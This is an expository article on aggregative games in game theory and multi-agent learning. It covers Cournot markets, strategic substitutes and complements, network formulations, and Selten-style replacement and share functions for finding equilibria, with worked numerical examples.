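# Aggregative games in multi-agent learning: modelling, equilibria, and learning on networks

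## What an aggregative game is

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In an aggregative game, what each participant gets depends on its own choice and on a summary of everyone else's, usually the sum or the average. For example, the time a driver loses on a crowded road depends on how many other cars there are, not on who is in them. The price an oil producer gets depends on how much oil all producers together bring to market. Economists worked out most of the theory. Researchers in multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn while affecting one another, now use it for systems such as power grids and communication networks.

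A game has a set of players, numbered 1 to N. Each player i picks an action x_i, here a number that cannot go below zero, such as barrels of oil, trips by car, or kilowatts drawn. All players pick at the same time, and each then receives a payoff u_i, which measures how good the outcome is for that player. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own action alone, though all the players might still gain by changing together.

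In a general game, player i's payoff u_i(x_1, ..., x_N) depends on the whole list of actions. In an aggregative game, the payoff has the form u_i(x_i, aggregate), so the other players' actions affect it only through a single summary, the aggregate. Some definitions, including the one in *Comparative Statics for Market Games* (Corchón, 1993), also count the player's own action in the aggregate. When the aggregate is a sum, this makes no difference, because a player can subtract its own action from the total.

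An aggregative game can take far fewer numbers to describe than a general game. Suppose 100 players each choose a whole number from 0 to 9. In a general game, a complete table of one player's payoffs has 10^100 entries, one for every combination of actions. If the payoff depends only on the player's own action and the sum of the others' actions, the table has 10 × 892 = 8,920 entries, because that sum ranges from 0 to 891. The player also has to forecast only one number, the sum, instead of 99 separate actions.

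A learner that sees the aggregate can also work out the payoffs its other actions would have given. Mu, Chen and Jia (2026), in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, build an algorithm on this and apply it to electricity users. Each user knows its own payoff formula, observes total demand (or infers it from the price), subtracts its own demand, and calculates the payoff of every action it might have taken, given the others' actual demand. Without the total, a user would learn only about the action it took.

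The benefit is limited in the Markov games that Mu and colleagues study, because actions also change the next state, which may depend on who did what and not just on the sum. Their agents therefore score all actions on the immediate payoff, but learn about later payoffs only from the action taken. The worst-case bound on the number of practice episodes does not improve either. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) had used the aggregate only to decide how long agents should wait between updates of their long-run estimates. Its bound is of the same order as the later one and matches earlier bounds for Markov games with no aggregate. Mu and colleagues prove a gain for cases where past aggregates predict the next one well.

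### The reference example

The reference example has N players and the payoff

u_i = a x_i − x_i²/2 − K x_i m_i

where m_i is the average action of the players that i responds to, for now all the others. The first term is a benefit of a per unit of action. The second is a cost that rises faster the more the player does. The third ties the player to the rest: each unit of x_i is worth K less for every unit in the others' average.

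To find the best response, hold m_i fixed and ask what a little more x_i adds. It adds a − x_i − K m_i. This marginal payoff falls steadily as x_i grows, so the payoff has a single peak, at the point where the marginal payoff reaches zero: x_i = a − K m_i. If that number is negative, the player does best to stop at zero. Hence

x_i = max(0, a − K m_i).

K is the reaction strength, the amount by which a player's best response falls when the others' average rises by one unit. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) uses the same payoff and best response, but with a separate weight on each pair of players. In the reference example, every pair has weight K/(N−1).

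Now suppose that all players choose the same x. Then m_i = x, the best response requires x = a − Kx, and the symmetric equilibrium is

x = a/(1 + K),

provided that K is greater than −1. With five players, a = 30 and K = 2, each player chooses 10 and receives 300 − 50 − 200 = 50. A player who moved to 14 while the others stayed at 10 would receive 42, and so would one who moved to 6.

The five players could do better by cooperating. If each chose 6, each would receive 90. But when the other four choose 6, a player's best response is 18, which gives a payoff of 162, so the players will not keep choosing 6 unless something outside the game enforces it.

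### The same game as a market

The textbook Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, is the reference example in other units. Let each firm produce x_i at a cost of c per unit, and let the price be A − bX, where X is the output of all firms together. Firm i's profit is (A − bX − c) x_i. Split X into the firm's own output and the rest, which is (N−1) m_i, and the profit becomes

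(A − c) x_i − b x_i² − b(N−1) x_i m_i.

Dividing a payoff by a positive constant does not change any best response, so we can divide by 2b. This gives the reference payoff with a = (A − c)/(2b) and K = (N−1)/2. The reaction strength K in this market therefore depends only on the number of firms. It is 1/2 for two firms, 2 for five, and 49.5 for a hundred.

A price of 70 − X and a unit cost of 10 give a = 30, and five firms give K = 2, so the numbers above still apply. Each firm produces 10, total output is 50, the price is 20 and each firm earns 100. Profits are twice the reference payoffs because 2b = 2. If each firm produced only 6, the price would be 40 and each would earn 180.

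In 1838, the French mathematician Augustin Cournot described this market in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, using two owners of identical springs who sell to the same public. Each owner's income depends on his own sales and on the price, which depends on their combined sales. Cournot traced how the owners adjust to each other in turn. In the reference example with N = 2, K = 1/2 and a = 30, the first owner starts by selling 30, as he would if he were alone. The second responds by selling 15, the first cuts back to 22.5, the second increases to 18.75, and their sales converge to 20 each, which is 30/(1 + 1/2).

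Cournot also saw that the owners would earn more if they made an agreement, but that only a formal contract could hold them to it, because either one can gain for a while by breaking it. He extended the argument to n producers, with the price falling as n grows. In the version with costs, the equilibrium price exceeds c by (A − c)/(N + 1), which approaches zero as the number of firms grows.

### Substitutes and complements

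In the reference example, player i's marginal payoff is a − x_i − K m_i, so the sign of K determines how players react to one another. If K is positive, a player's best response falls as the others do more, and the actions are strategic substitutes; if K is negative, it rises, and they are strategic complements. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer drew this distinction for firms in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, according to whether more aggressive play by one firm lowers or raises its rivals' marginal profits.

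A congested road is an example of substitutes. Let x_i be the number of trips commuter i makes on it each month. When others drive more, the road slows down and each trip is worth less, so commuter i takes the train more often. The traffic on one road can be summarised by a single number, but a whole road system needs a list with one entry per road. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) uses such a list to fit congestion games into the aggregative class.

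When offices adopt a shared standard, their actions reinforce each other instead. Let x_i be the number of documents that office i keeps in a common file format. Each further document in the format is worth more when the other offices use it more. *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) counts technology adoption among the usual cases of complements. With a = 30 and K = −1/2, an office that ignored the others would choose 30, but the equilibrium is 60, because each office's use encourages the others to use the format more. As K falls towards −1, the equilibrium grows without limit, and for K ≤ −1 there is none unless something caps the actions. Real situations usually have a cap. In Bramoullé and Kranton's example, a student influenced by hard-working classmates still cannot study more than twenty-four hours a day.

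Substitutes need not harm one another. If my neighbours look after the street, I benefit, and I also do less of it myself. In such a case the payoff has a further term that depends only on the others' actions, which changes how well off the player is but not its best response. Competition in quantities makes actions substitutes with the straight-line demand used above, but Bulow and colleagues show that it can make them complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a one per cent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage.

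### Where the idea came from

Cournot's market is an aggregative game, but the general class had no name until 1970, when the economist Reinhard Selten introduced it in a monograph on the pricing of firms with several products. Selten proved that an equilibrium exists by writing each player's action as a function of the total and then finding a total equal to the sum of the resulting actions. This reduces a problem with N unknowns to a problem with one.

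In *Efficiency properties of strategies market games*, Dubey, Mas-Colell and Shubik (1980) made the property an aggregation axiom, which requires that what a trader receives depend only on the trader's own action and the mean action of all traders. Together with some further conditions, the axiom implies that when there are so many traders that each is negligible, every equilibrium is perfectly competitive, with all traders taking prices as given. With finitely many traders, the same axioms do not guarantee an efficient outcome.

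Corchón's 1993 working paper used the name "market games", but the 1994 article called them "aggregative games", the name still used today. Its definition covers the Cournot market, pollution, the use of common resources, contributions to public goods and wage-setting by trade unions. Corchón also studied what happens when a player joins. If each player's marginal payoff falls as its own action rises and as the total rises, a newcomer who takes part lowers the action of every player already active and raises the total. In the market above, adding a sixth firm changes K from 2 to 2.5, lowers each firm's output from 10 to about 8.6, and raises total output from 50 to about 51.4.

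### What the definitions leave open

The formula a/(1 + K) gives the only equilibrium in which all players choose the same action, but there can be others. Take two players with a = 30 and K = 2. Both choosing 10 is an equilibrium. Another is one player choosing 30 and the other 0, since the idle player's best response is max(0, 30 − 60) = 0 and the active player's best response to 0 is 30. Swapping the roles gives a third. The five firms with the same K have only the symmetric equilibrium, because each firm's reaction is spread over four rivals. Knowing that a game is aggregative and that actions are substitutes is not enough to determine the number of equilibria. Corchón proved that practically any decreasing curve can be a player's best response in some aggregative game, so two such curves can cross many times.

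Learners do not always reach an equilibrium. Cournot's two owners do, but Corchón remarks that with linear demand and costs the equilibrium is unstable for more than two firms. The five-firm market is an example. If every firm starts at 11, just above the equilibrium of 10, and then chooses its best response to the average output it saw in the previous round, output per firm runs 8, 14, 2, 26, 0, 30, and then alternates between 0 and 30 indefinitely. The next question is whether a more cautious rule would bring the firms back to 10, and how cautious it must be.

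A network can limit which players affect each other's payoffs or which players can communicate. In the first case, the only other players who affect a player's payoff are its neighbours, as when a shop competes with the shops on its own street. Then m_i differs from one player to the next, and the equilibrium depends on the shape of the network. In the second case, everybody's action matters but a player can exchange messages with only a few others. *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs* (2016) studies this case, with players that estimate the overall aggregate from what their neighbours pass on. They have to choose actions while that estimate is still wrong, and those actions change the aggregate they are estimating.

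## Choosing the aggregate and the network

A modeller who writes a situation as an aggregative game must decide what goes into the aggregate, who affects whom, and who can communicate with whom. Some of these decisions change the equilibrium, and some determine whether a learning rule that works for five players also works for five hundred.

### Sum or average

In the reference example, players respond to the average of the others' actions. Suppose they respond to the sum S_i instead, and that each unit in the sum lowers a player's best response by 1/2:

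x_i = max(0, 30 − S_i/2).

Since S_i is N − 1 times the average, this game is the reference example with K = (N − 1)/2. With five players, it is the market from the previous section. K grows as more players join, so each one reacts more strongly to the average. If the game instead uses the average with K fixed at 2, the equilibrium action is 10 for any number of players.

| Players | K, using the sum | Action per player, using the sum | Action per player, using the average |
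|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 1.18 | 10 |
| 500 | 249.5 | 0.12 | 10 |

If each of the 500 players raises its action 0.01 above equilibrium, each player's best response falls by about 2.5, which takes it to zero. A learning rule tuned on five players will therefore overshoot badly on 500.

Whether to use the sum or the average of the players' actions depends on whether the resource they share grows with the number of players. A road has the same number of lanes however many people drive on it, so the sum is the natural choice. If a utility adds capacity for every new customer, the average load is better.

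In a market, letting demand grow with the number of firms does not by itself keep K down. Let the price be A − βx̄, where x̄ is the average output of all firms, and let the cost be c per unit. Firm i's marginal profit is then

A − c − 2(β/N) x_i − β((N − 1)/N) m_i,

and K, the ratio of the last coefficient to the one before it, is still (N − 1)/2. Each rival's effect on the price shrinks, but so does the firm's own effect, which is the only thing that limits its output. If each firm also has a cost of x_i²/2, K becomes β(N − 1)/(N + 2β), which stays below β. For β = 2 it is 0.89 with five firms and 1.90 with a hundred.

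*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) sets a bound γ on how far one player can move the aggregate. This bound may shrink as the number of players N grows, but no faster than 1/N, because otherwise each payoff would become practically independent of what the others do.

Papers also differ in which form they use. The symbol x̄ stands for the sum in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs* and for the average in *Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games* (2026). In the first paper, players estimate the average and multiply it by N, so with 100 players an error of 0.1 in the estimate becomes an error of 10 in the total.

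### Whether a player counts itself

A player can take its own action out of a sum by subtracting it. For an average, if x̄ covers all N players and m_i covers everyone except i, then

m_i = (N x̄ − x_i)/(N − 1).

Putting this into the reference payoff with N = 5, a = 30 and K = 2 gives u_i = 30x_i − 2.5 x_i x̄. The squared term cancels, but the game is unchanged, and each player still receives 50 when all choose 10.

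In the converted form, it is easy to program a learner incorrectly by holding x̄ fixed when calculating the marginal payoff of x_i. This gives 30 − 2.5x̄, which is 5 at the equilibrium, so all five players keep increasing their actions until x̄ reaches 12. In the market version, the price has then fallen to the unit cost and no player makes a profit. The correct marginal payoff includes the further term −2.5x_i/5, because each player's action has a weight of one fifth in the average, and it is zero when every player chooses the equilibrium action of 10.

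Changing the average in the payoff formula also changes the game. If we replace m_i with x̄ in the reference payoff, so that u_i = 30x_i − x_i²/2 − 2x_i x̄, the five players' equilibrium action falls from 10 to 8.82. With 100 players it is 9.93, so the difference matters mostly in small groups.

### One number, several numbers or counts

A single-number aggregate may leave out something the players care about. *Network Aggregative Games and Distributed Mean Field Control via Consensus Theory* (Parise, Grammatico and colleagues, 2015) describes buildings that plan their electricity use over several periods, where the price in each period depends on average use in that period. If the periods are the hours of one day, the aggregate is a list of 24 averages. The daily total would be the same whether everyone drew power at seven in the evening or spread the same use evenly over the day.

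Cummings and colleagues allow an aggregate with d entries, each a sum of the players' contributions. This covers anonymous games, in which a player cares how many others choose each action but not who they are. The aggregate then lists these counts, and d is the number of actions. It also covers weighted congestion games, in which players choose facilities such as roads and some players take up more room than others, as a lorry does compared with a car. There the aggregate lists the total weight on each facility.

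Aggregates with more components require larger payoff tables. In the earlier example of 100 players who each choose a whole number from 0 to 9, a payoff table based on the sum had 8,920 entries. If payoffs depend instead on how many of the others choose each number, the table has about 39 trillion entries.

The equilibrium algorithm of Cummings and colleagues takes time that grows polynomially with the number of players N but exponentially with d. They use it in a mediator, a program that asks players about their payoffs and suggests an action to each. A player can gain a little by lying to the mediator or ignoring its advice, but the gain is at most proportional to √d/N^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling d therefore requires nearly three times as many players to keep the same guarantee.

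### Finitely many players or a continuum

When there are many players, a modeller can replace them with a continuum, such as the points between 0 and 1, in which each player is too small to move the aggregate. Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*, study games in which everyone chooses from the same finite list of actions and payoffs depend on the share of players choosing each one. These shares are the counts of an anonymous game divided by N. In *Nonatomic Aggregative Games with Infinitely Many Types* (2019), players can differ in their costs and in the actions open to them, and the aggregate is the integral of all their actions. If the population has total size one, that integral is an average, so a game whose aggregate is a sum must be rescaled before its players are replaced by a continuum.

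In a continuum, players can ignore their own effect on the aggregate, which leads to a Wardrop equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. Ignoring this effect in a finite game introduces an error. For example, with the payoff 30x_i − x_i²/2 − 2x_i x̄, players who treat x̄ as fixed all choose 10 and receive 50. With five players, one who accounted for its own effect could gain 4.44 by reducing its choice to 7.78. With 100 players, it could gain at most 0.02.

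The error can be large in relative terms even when N is large. In the Cournot market with constant unit costs and a fixed demand curve, 100 firms that ignore their own effect on the price each miss a gain of 0.045, about a quarter of the Nash equilibrium payoff of roughly 0.18.

*A distributed algorithm for average aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Parise, Gentile and Lygeros, 2017) distinguishes its games from mean-field games, a well-known class of continuum models. Mean-field games unfold over time with random events, and their players are typically alike or know the statistical distribution of the others' characteristics. The games in the 2017 paper are played once, by any number of players who know nothing about the others.

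### Who affects whom, and who hears whom

The phrase "agents see only their neighbours" can refer to either kind of network from the previous section, one that limits who affects whose payoff or one that limits who can communicate.

If only neighbours matter, player i responds to its neighbour aggregate

z_i = sum over j of G_ij x_j,

where G_ij is the weight of player j's action in player i's payoff, and G_ii = 0. The matrix G is the interaction network. It need not be symmetric, since a corner shop may feel the effect of a supermarket that hardly notices the shop. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, use the best response max(0, a_i − K_i z_i), which is the reference example with separate values of a and K for each player. In *Who Matters to Whom* (2026), which models how people's peers influence them, each row of G sums to one, so z_i is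 a weighted average. If G instead has a one for every link, z_i is a sum.

The choice between sum and average now affects some players more than others, because they have different numbers of neighbours. Suppose a shop on a square competes with four shops on side streets, and each of those competes only with the shop on the square. Let a = 30 and K = 1/2. If shops respond to the average of their competitors' choices, all five choose 20. If they respond to the sum, the shop on the square would face four times as much pressure as any other if all five chose the same amount. In the only equilibrium, it chooses 0 and the others choose 30.

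A network model can also have a continuum of players. *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games* (2025) studies network games as the number of players grows. In the limit no single neighbour has any effect, but players in different positions still face different aggregates.

Now suppose the links in the same star carry only messages. Five firms sell in one market, so each firm's payoff depends on the average output of all the others. The central firm hears from every other firm, and the outer firms hear only from the central one. *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs* uses a similar star of six firms as its example of a communication network. Let K = 1/2 again, with a = 45 for the central firm and 30 for the rest. In equilibrium, the central firm produces 35.7 and each outer firm 18.6.

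If the outer firms mistake the one output they hear about for the industry average, they settle at 10 each while the central firm produces 40. Given what the others are producing, an outer firm would do best to produce 21.25. The firms have reached the equilibrium of a different game, in which the communication network is also the interaction network.

The interaction network determines what information players must exchange. If everyone's payoff depends on the same average, all players estimate the same number, and a communication network that connects them all is enough. *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs* lets the links change between rounds, as long as those active within some fixed number of rounds together connect everyone.

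If different players need to know about different actions, a connected communication network is not always enough. *A Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Graphical Games* (Salehisadaghiani and Pavel, 2017) gives an example with four players, each of whom tracks only the actions that affect its own cost. Player 3 needs to know player 4's action, but the only path between them runs through players 1 and 2. Player 4's action does not affect player 2's cost, so player 2 does not track it and cannot pass it on. The paper therefore requires a path of at most two links between any two players who affect each other.

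In the 2017 algorithm of Parise and colleagues, players average what they hear from their neighbours several times before they change their actions. With one round of averaging, each player responds to its neighbours' average, as in a game with local payoffs. With more rounds, the local averages approach the population average used in the original game, and the equilibrium of the local game approaches an equilibrium of the original one.

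Authors do not name the two kinds of game consistently. Parise and Ozdaglar reserve "aggregative" for games in which one aggregate is common to all players, and call games with a separate z_i for each player "network games". Parise and colleagues had called the latter "network aggregative games" in 2015. Zhu, Zhang and You (2021), in *Networked Aggregative Games with Linear Convergence*, used "networked aggregative games" for games with a common aggregate in which players communicate only with neighbours. It is safer to look for two matrices, one for payoffs and one for messages, than to rely on the name. Salehisadaghiani and Pavel call these the interference graph and the communication graph. In their terms, a game with a common aggregate has a complete interference graph, with a link between every two players.

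### Testing whether a game is aggregative

A modeller can test an aggregate by comparing two sets of actions by a player's opponents that give the same aggregate. If the player's payoff differs between the two for any action of its own, the game is not aggregative with that aggregate. The payoffs must be equal for every such pair, but when they come from a simulator, the modeller can check only some pairs, so the test can rule out an aggregate but cannot prove that it is right. Two-player games always pass when the aggregate is a sum, because the sum over one opponent is that opponent's action.

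In some games, a player's payoff depends on more than the sum of its rivals' efforts. Suppose a player puts the same effort x_i into separate contests against two rivals, and wins against rival j with probability x_i/(x_i + x_j). If the player's effort is 10, it can expect to win 1 contest when the rivals' efforts are 10 and 10, but about 1.25 when they are 19 and 1, which have the same sum. No other continuous one-number summary would work either, because the expected wins at all possible levels of x_i determine the rivals' two efforts, though not which rival made which. Parise and Ozdaglar note that the contests studied by Xu and Zhou fall outside their framework because costs there depend on each rival's strategy separately.

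Other games are not aggregative when the aggregate is the sum of actions, but are aggregative with a different summary. Suppose that a factory making x_j units emits x_j² units of smoke, and that all factories suffer from the total smoke. Outputs of 10 and 10 have the same sum as outputs of 5 and 15, but the first pair produces 200 units of smoke and the second produces 250. The game is aggregative if the aggregate is total smoke. Cornes and Hartley call such games generalised aggregative games. *The Use of Symmetry for Models with Variable-size Variables* (2023) gives their definition, in which the aggregate is a sum of h_j(x_j) and the function h_j can differ from player to player.

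*Aggregative games and best-reply potentials* (Jensen, 2010) extends aggregation to quasi-aggregative games, which cover most earlier definitions. In one example, a player's payoff depends on their own action and on a linear combination of the mean and variance of all players' actions. Actions of 10 and 10 have the same mean as actions of 5 and 15, but the first pair has a variance of 0 and the second has a variance of 25. Under Jensen's conditions, a quasi-aggregative game has an equilibrium even if payoffs have several peaks.

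Any game can be called aggregative if the aggregate is allowed enough entries. *Linear convergence in time-varying generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (2023) mentions in a footnote that the full list of actions could serve as the aggregate. *The Use of Symmetry* proves a related result: if payoffs are continuous and do not depend on who does what, the game is always aggregative in the generalised sense, provided the aggregate may have several entries. With two rivals, for example, the sum and the sum of squares of their actions are enough. If these are 20 and 232, one rival must have played 14 and the other 6. Calling a game aggregative is therefore informative only if the aggregate has far fewer entries than the game has players.

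The test can also be too strict, because a player's best response depends only on the differences between the payoffs of its own actions. In an opinion model from the 2015 paper by Parise and colleagues, each person holds an opinion between 0 and 1. Person i's cost is the weighted sum of the squared distances to the friends' opinions, plus θ_i times the squared distance to person i's own initial opinion x_i(0). Suppose person i is at 0.5 and has two friends with equal weights. If both friends are at 0.5, the cost from disagreement is 0. If they are at 0.2 and 0.8, their average is the same but the cost is 0.09, so the game fails the test. Yet moving from 0.5 to 0.6 raises that cost by 0.01 in both cases. The best opinion is (σ_i + θ_i x_i(0))/(1 + θ_i), which depends on the friends' opinions only through their weighted average σ_i.

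## Finding the equilibria by solving for the total

Selten's 1970 method solves for the total X of all the actions. It works when all players share one aggregate and that aggregate is a sum. Later economists used the method to count equilibria and to work out how they change.

Best responses are awkward to combine because each one depends on a different number, the total of everybody except that player. Dickson (2017), in *Multiple-aggregate games*, describes the way around this. Fix X, with player i's own action included, and find the action x_i that player i could take in an equilibrium with that total. The others then contribute X − x_i, and x_i has to be a best response to that. The resulting function r_i(X) is player i's replacement function. All the replacement functions depend on the same X, so they can simply be added up, and X is an equilibrium total when

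r_1(X) + ... + r_N(X) = X.

In the five-firm market from the first section, with a price of 70 − X and a unit cost of 10, a firm's best response to rivals who produce y in total is 30 − y/2. Setting x_i equal to this, with y = X − x_i, and solving for x_i gives r_i(X) = 60 − X, or zero if X is above 60. Together the five firms produce 300 − 5X, which equals X when X = 50, so each firm produces 10, as before.

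The name "replacement function" comes from Cornes and Hartley's *The Geometry of Aggregative Games* (2005). If a firm's 10 units are removed from the total of 50, the firm will choose to put exactly 10 back. Selten called it the "cumulative best reply", and Novshek, whose work is discussed below, called it the "backward reaction correspondence".

### Three firms with different costs

Let the price be 10 − X, and let firms 1, 2 and 3 have unit costs of 1, 2 and 6. Firm i's marginal profit is 10 − X − x_i − c_i, so

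r_1 = 9 − X, r_2 = 8 − X, r_3 = 4 − X,

with zero in place of any negative value. If all three firms are active, the sum is 21 − 3X, which equals X at 5.25. But at that total firm 3 would have to produce −1.25. With only firms 1 and 2 active, 17 − 2X = X gives X = 17/3, or about 5.67. The outputs are 10/3, 7/3 and 0, and the price is 13/3, well below firm 3's cost of 6.

Removing firm 3 raised the total, which makes producing even less attractive to that firm, so it has no reason to re-enter. In this kind of market, we can therefore safely drop every firm whose calculated output is negative and solve again.

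Cornes and Hartley define two values for each player. The dropout value is the total at which the player stops taking part, here 9, 8 and 4 for firms 1, 2 and 3. The participation value is what the player would choose if it were alone, here 4.5, 4 and 2. An equilibrium total can never be below any player's participation value, because that player alone would then want to produce more than the total. We can therefore tell without solving any equations that firm 3 produces nothing in equilibrium, since firm 1's participation value of 4.5 is above firm 3's dropout value of 4. Even as a monopolist, firm 1 would charge 5.50, which is less than the 6 it costs firm 3 to produce a unit.

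### Why there is only one crossing

In this market, each replacement function falls until it reaches zero and then stays there. Their sum therefore never rises as X grows, so it can equal X at most once. It equals X at least once because it is above X at X = 4.5, where firm 1's replacement value is 4.5 and firm 2's is 3.5, and below X at X = 9, where both are zero.

Replacement functions fall in this way under the condition that Corchón called strong concavity and attached to the entry result in the first section. It requires player i's marginal payoff T_i(x_i, X) to fall when x_i rises with X held fixed, and when X rises with x_i held fixed. An active player chooses x_i so that T_i is zero. If X rises, T_i drops below zero, and only a smaller x_i can bring it back to zero. For an inactive player, T_i(0, X) is zero or negative, and a higher X lowers it further, so the player stays inactive.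 Every replacement function is therefore decreasing wherever it is positive, and there is at most one equilibrium.

Frank Hahn imposed the same two requirements on Cournot firms in 1962, when he studied whether their adjustments settle down. With a price p(X) and costs c_i(x_i), firm i's marginal profit is p(X) + x_i p′(X) − c_i′(x_i). The first requirement is that p′(X) is less than c_i″(x_i), so marginal cost must not fall as fast as the price. The second is that p′(X) + x_i p″(X) is negative, which holds for a straight-line demand curve because p″ is zero and p′ is negative.

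Uniqueness does not follow from the fact that each player's best response is a contraction, a function that brings any two inputs closer together. Under strong concavity, each best response falls by less than one unit when the others' total rises by one, so it is a contraction and has only one fixed point. But an equilibrium is a fixed point of all the best responses together, and together they may not form a contraction. In the five-firm market, a firm's best response falls by 1/2 for each extra unit from its rivals, so it falls by 2 if all four rivals produce one unit more. When all five firms respond at once, they double their distance from the equilibrium each time, which is why output went 11, 8, 14, 2 in the first section. The equilibrium is still unique, because 300 − 5X = X has one solution. Whether players who adjust their actions reach it is a separate question about learning.

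### When replacement functions rise

If a player's best response changes by β for each extra unit from the others, its replacement function changes by β/(1 + β) for each extra unit of the total. If X rises by 1 and x_i changes by d, the others' total changes by 1 − d, so d = β(1 − d). In the reference example, β = −K/(N − 1).

| Game | β | Slope of each replacement function | Equilibrium totals |
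|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms, a = 30, K = 2 | −1/2 | −1 | 50 |
| Five offices, a = 30, K = −1/2 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 300 |
| Two players, a = 30, K = 2 | −2 | 2 | 20 and 30 |
| Two offices, a = −10, K = −2, at most 30 documents each | 2 | 2/3 | 0, 20 and 60 |

The slopes in the table apply where a player's action is neither at zero nor at a cap.

Rising replacement functions can still give a single equilibrium. For the five offices that share a file format, the sum of the five functions rises by 5/9 for each unit of X, so it equals X only once, at X = 300. When K reaches −1, the sum becomes 120 + X, which never equals X, so there is no equilibrium. The formula a/(1 + K) is also undefined at that value.

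The two offices in the last row dislike the format unless the other office uses it. If one keeps y documents in it, the other wants to keep 2y − 10, up to a cap of 30. Neither office keeps any while X is below 5. Above that, each office's replacement function rises by 2/3 per unit of X until it reaches the cap, so their sum rises by 4/3 per unit. The sum equals X at 20, then exceeds it until X reaches 60, where both offices are at the cap and the sum equals X again.

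The two players in the third row are the pair from the first section with three equilibria. Their actions are substitutes, but each player's best response falls by two units for every unit the other adds, which makes the replacement function slope upwards. The function also has two branches, because at a total between 15 and 30 a player may be choosing either 2X − 30 or nothing. If both players are on the upper branch, 4X − 60 = X gives a total of 20, with 10 each. If either player is at zero, 2X − 30 = X gives a total of 30, all from the other player.

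At K = N − 1, the boundary between this case and the well-behaved one, a best response falls by exactly as much as the others add. The active players then have no reason to change their actions when the total is 30, however they divide it, but they do at any other total. Something similar can happen when demand has a kink. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, the price is 2 − X up to a total of 1 and falls twice as fast after that, and two firms each have a unit cost of 1/3. The total is 1 in every equilibrium, but either firm may produce anything from 1/3 to 2/3, with the other producing the rest.

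### Using shares instead of amounts

Strong concavity excludes some common models. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth 100. Player i wins with probability x_i/X and pays c_i for each unit of effort, with c_1 = 1 and c_2 = 3. The marginal payoff is 100(X − x_i)/X² − c_i, and the replacement function is

r_i(X) = X − c_i X²/100.

This function rises and then falls, and player 1's is still rising at the equilibrium. Strong concavity fails for any contestant who supplies more than half of the total effort, because a higher total then increases that contestant's marginal payoff.

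Cornes and Hartley deal with this by dividing r_i(X) by X. The share function s_i(X) = r_i(X)/X gives player i's share of the total, and in equilibrium the shares add up to 1. In the contest, s_i(X) = 1 − c_i X/100, a straight line that falls as X grows. The two shares add up to 2 − 4X/100, which equals 1 at X = 25, so player 1 supplies 18.75 and player 2 supplies 6.25.

They prove that the share function exists, and falls wherever it is positive, exactly when the player is what they call regular. Regularity has three parts:

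- The player's best responses to any given total of the others form an interval, which may be a single point.
- For any X, at most one action is consistent with that total.
- For any share between 0 and 1, at most one total is consistent with that share.

If all players are regular and at least one has a positive participation value, the game has exactly one equilibrium with a positive total. Contestants have no participation value, because a player without rivals would want to win the prize with the smallest positive effort, and there is no smallest positive number. In that case, the theorem requires the players' shares to add up to more than 1 as X approaches zero. In this limit, the shares add up to 2 with two contestants but only to 1 with one, so a contest with a single player has no equilibrium.

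The five offices are also regular, since each one's share, 1/9 + 80/(3X), falls as the total X rises, even though its amount rises. Regularity is close to the weakest condition on individual players that rules out multiple equilibria. Cornes and Hartley show that one player can fall slightly short of it, but any further relaxation allows games with several equilibria.

### Payoffs with several peaks

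A set-up cost gives a firm's profit two peaks, one at zero and one at a sizeable output. Suppose four identical firms sell at a price of 10 − X, with a unit cost of 1 and a set-up cost of 4 for any firm that produces. If a firm's rivals produce y in total, its best positive output is (9 − y)/2, which earns ((9 − y)/2)² before the set-up cost. This covers the set-up cost only if y is at most 5. The best response therefore falls gradually to 2 as y rises to 5, then drops to 0. If all four firms were active, each would produce 1.8 and lose money, and if none were, each would want to start. So there is no equilibrium in which all four produce the same amount, and the usual existence theorems do not apply because they assume concave profits.

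Novshek (1984), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, proved that an equilibrium exists anyway. His main condition is that a firm's marginal revenue never rises when its rivals produce more. Costs can have almost any shape, as long as producing more never costs less. The condition on marginal revenue means that a firm's best response can jump down but not up as its rivals' output rises. When rivals produce more, the extra revenue from choosing a large output over a small one does not rise and the extra cost stays the same, so a firm that preferred the small output will not switch to the large one.

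Novshek's proof starts from a very large total, at which every firm produces nothing, and lowers it. In the example, 0 remains each firm's only option until X falls to 7, where a firm may also produce 9 − X, which is 2. Firms switch to this second option one at a time, as long as the sum of their outputs does not exceed X. Three firms can switch, for a sum of 6, but a fourth would raise it to 8. As X falls further, the three firms' outputs grow until their sum, 3(9 − X), equals X at 6.75. Each of the three then produces 2.25 and the fourth produces nothing. The proof finds an equilibrium but does not show that it is the only one. In the example, two firms producing 3 each is another.

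The procedure can get stuck if some firm's best response falls by more than one unit for each unit its rivals add, because that firm's branch may end before the sum reaches X. Novshek then raises X again and moves only that firm along the rising part of its curve, where the sum must overtake X.

His condition is hard to relax. If it fails at an output that could be some firm's best choice, he can construct a set of firms for which no equilibrium exists. In one of his examples, two firms have constant unit costs of about 1.10 and 0.95. The price falls from 2 to about 1 as total output rises to 0.99, stays near 1 until output passes 5, and then collapses. When the low-cost firm produces about half a unit, the other firm enters with a small amount. The low-cost firm's best reply is to produce about 5 units at a price just above its cost, which makes the other firm leave. The low-cost firm then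 earns more by going back to half a unit. This could not happen if the two firms had the same marginal costs, and these were constant or rising. McManus had shown in the 1960s that such firms always have a symmetric equilibrium, because their best responses jump only upwards.

### One function for everybody

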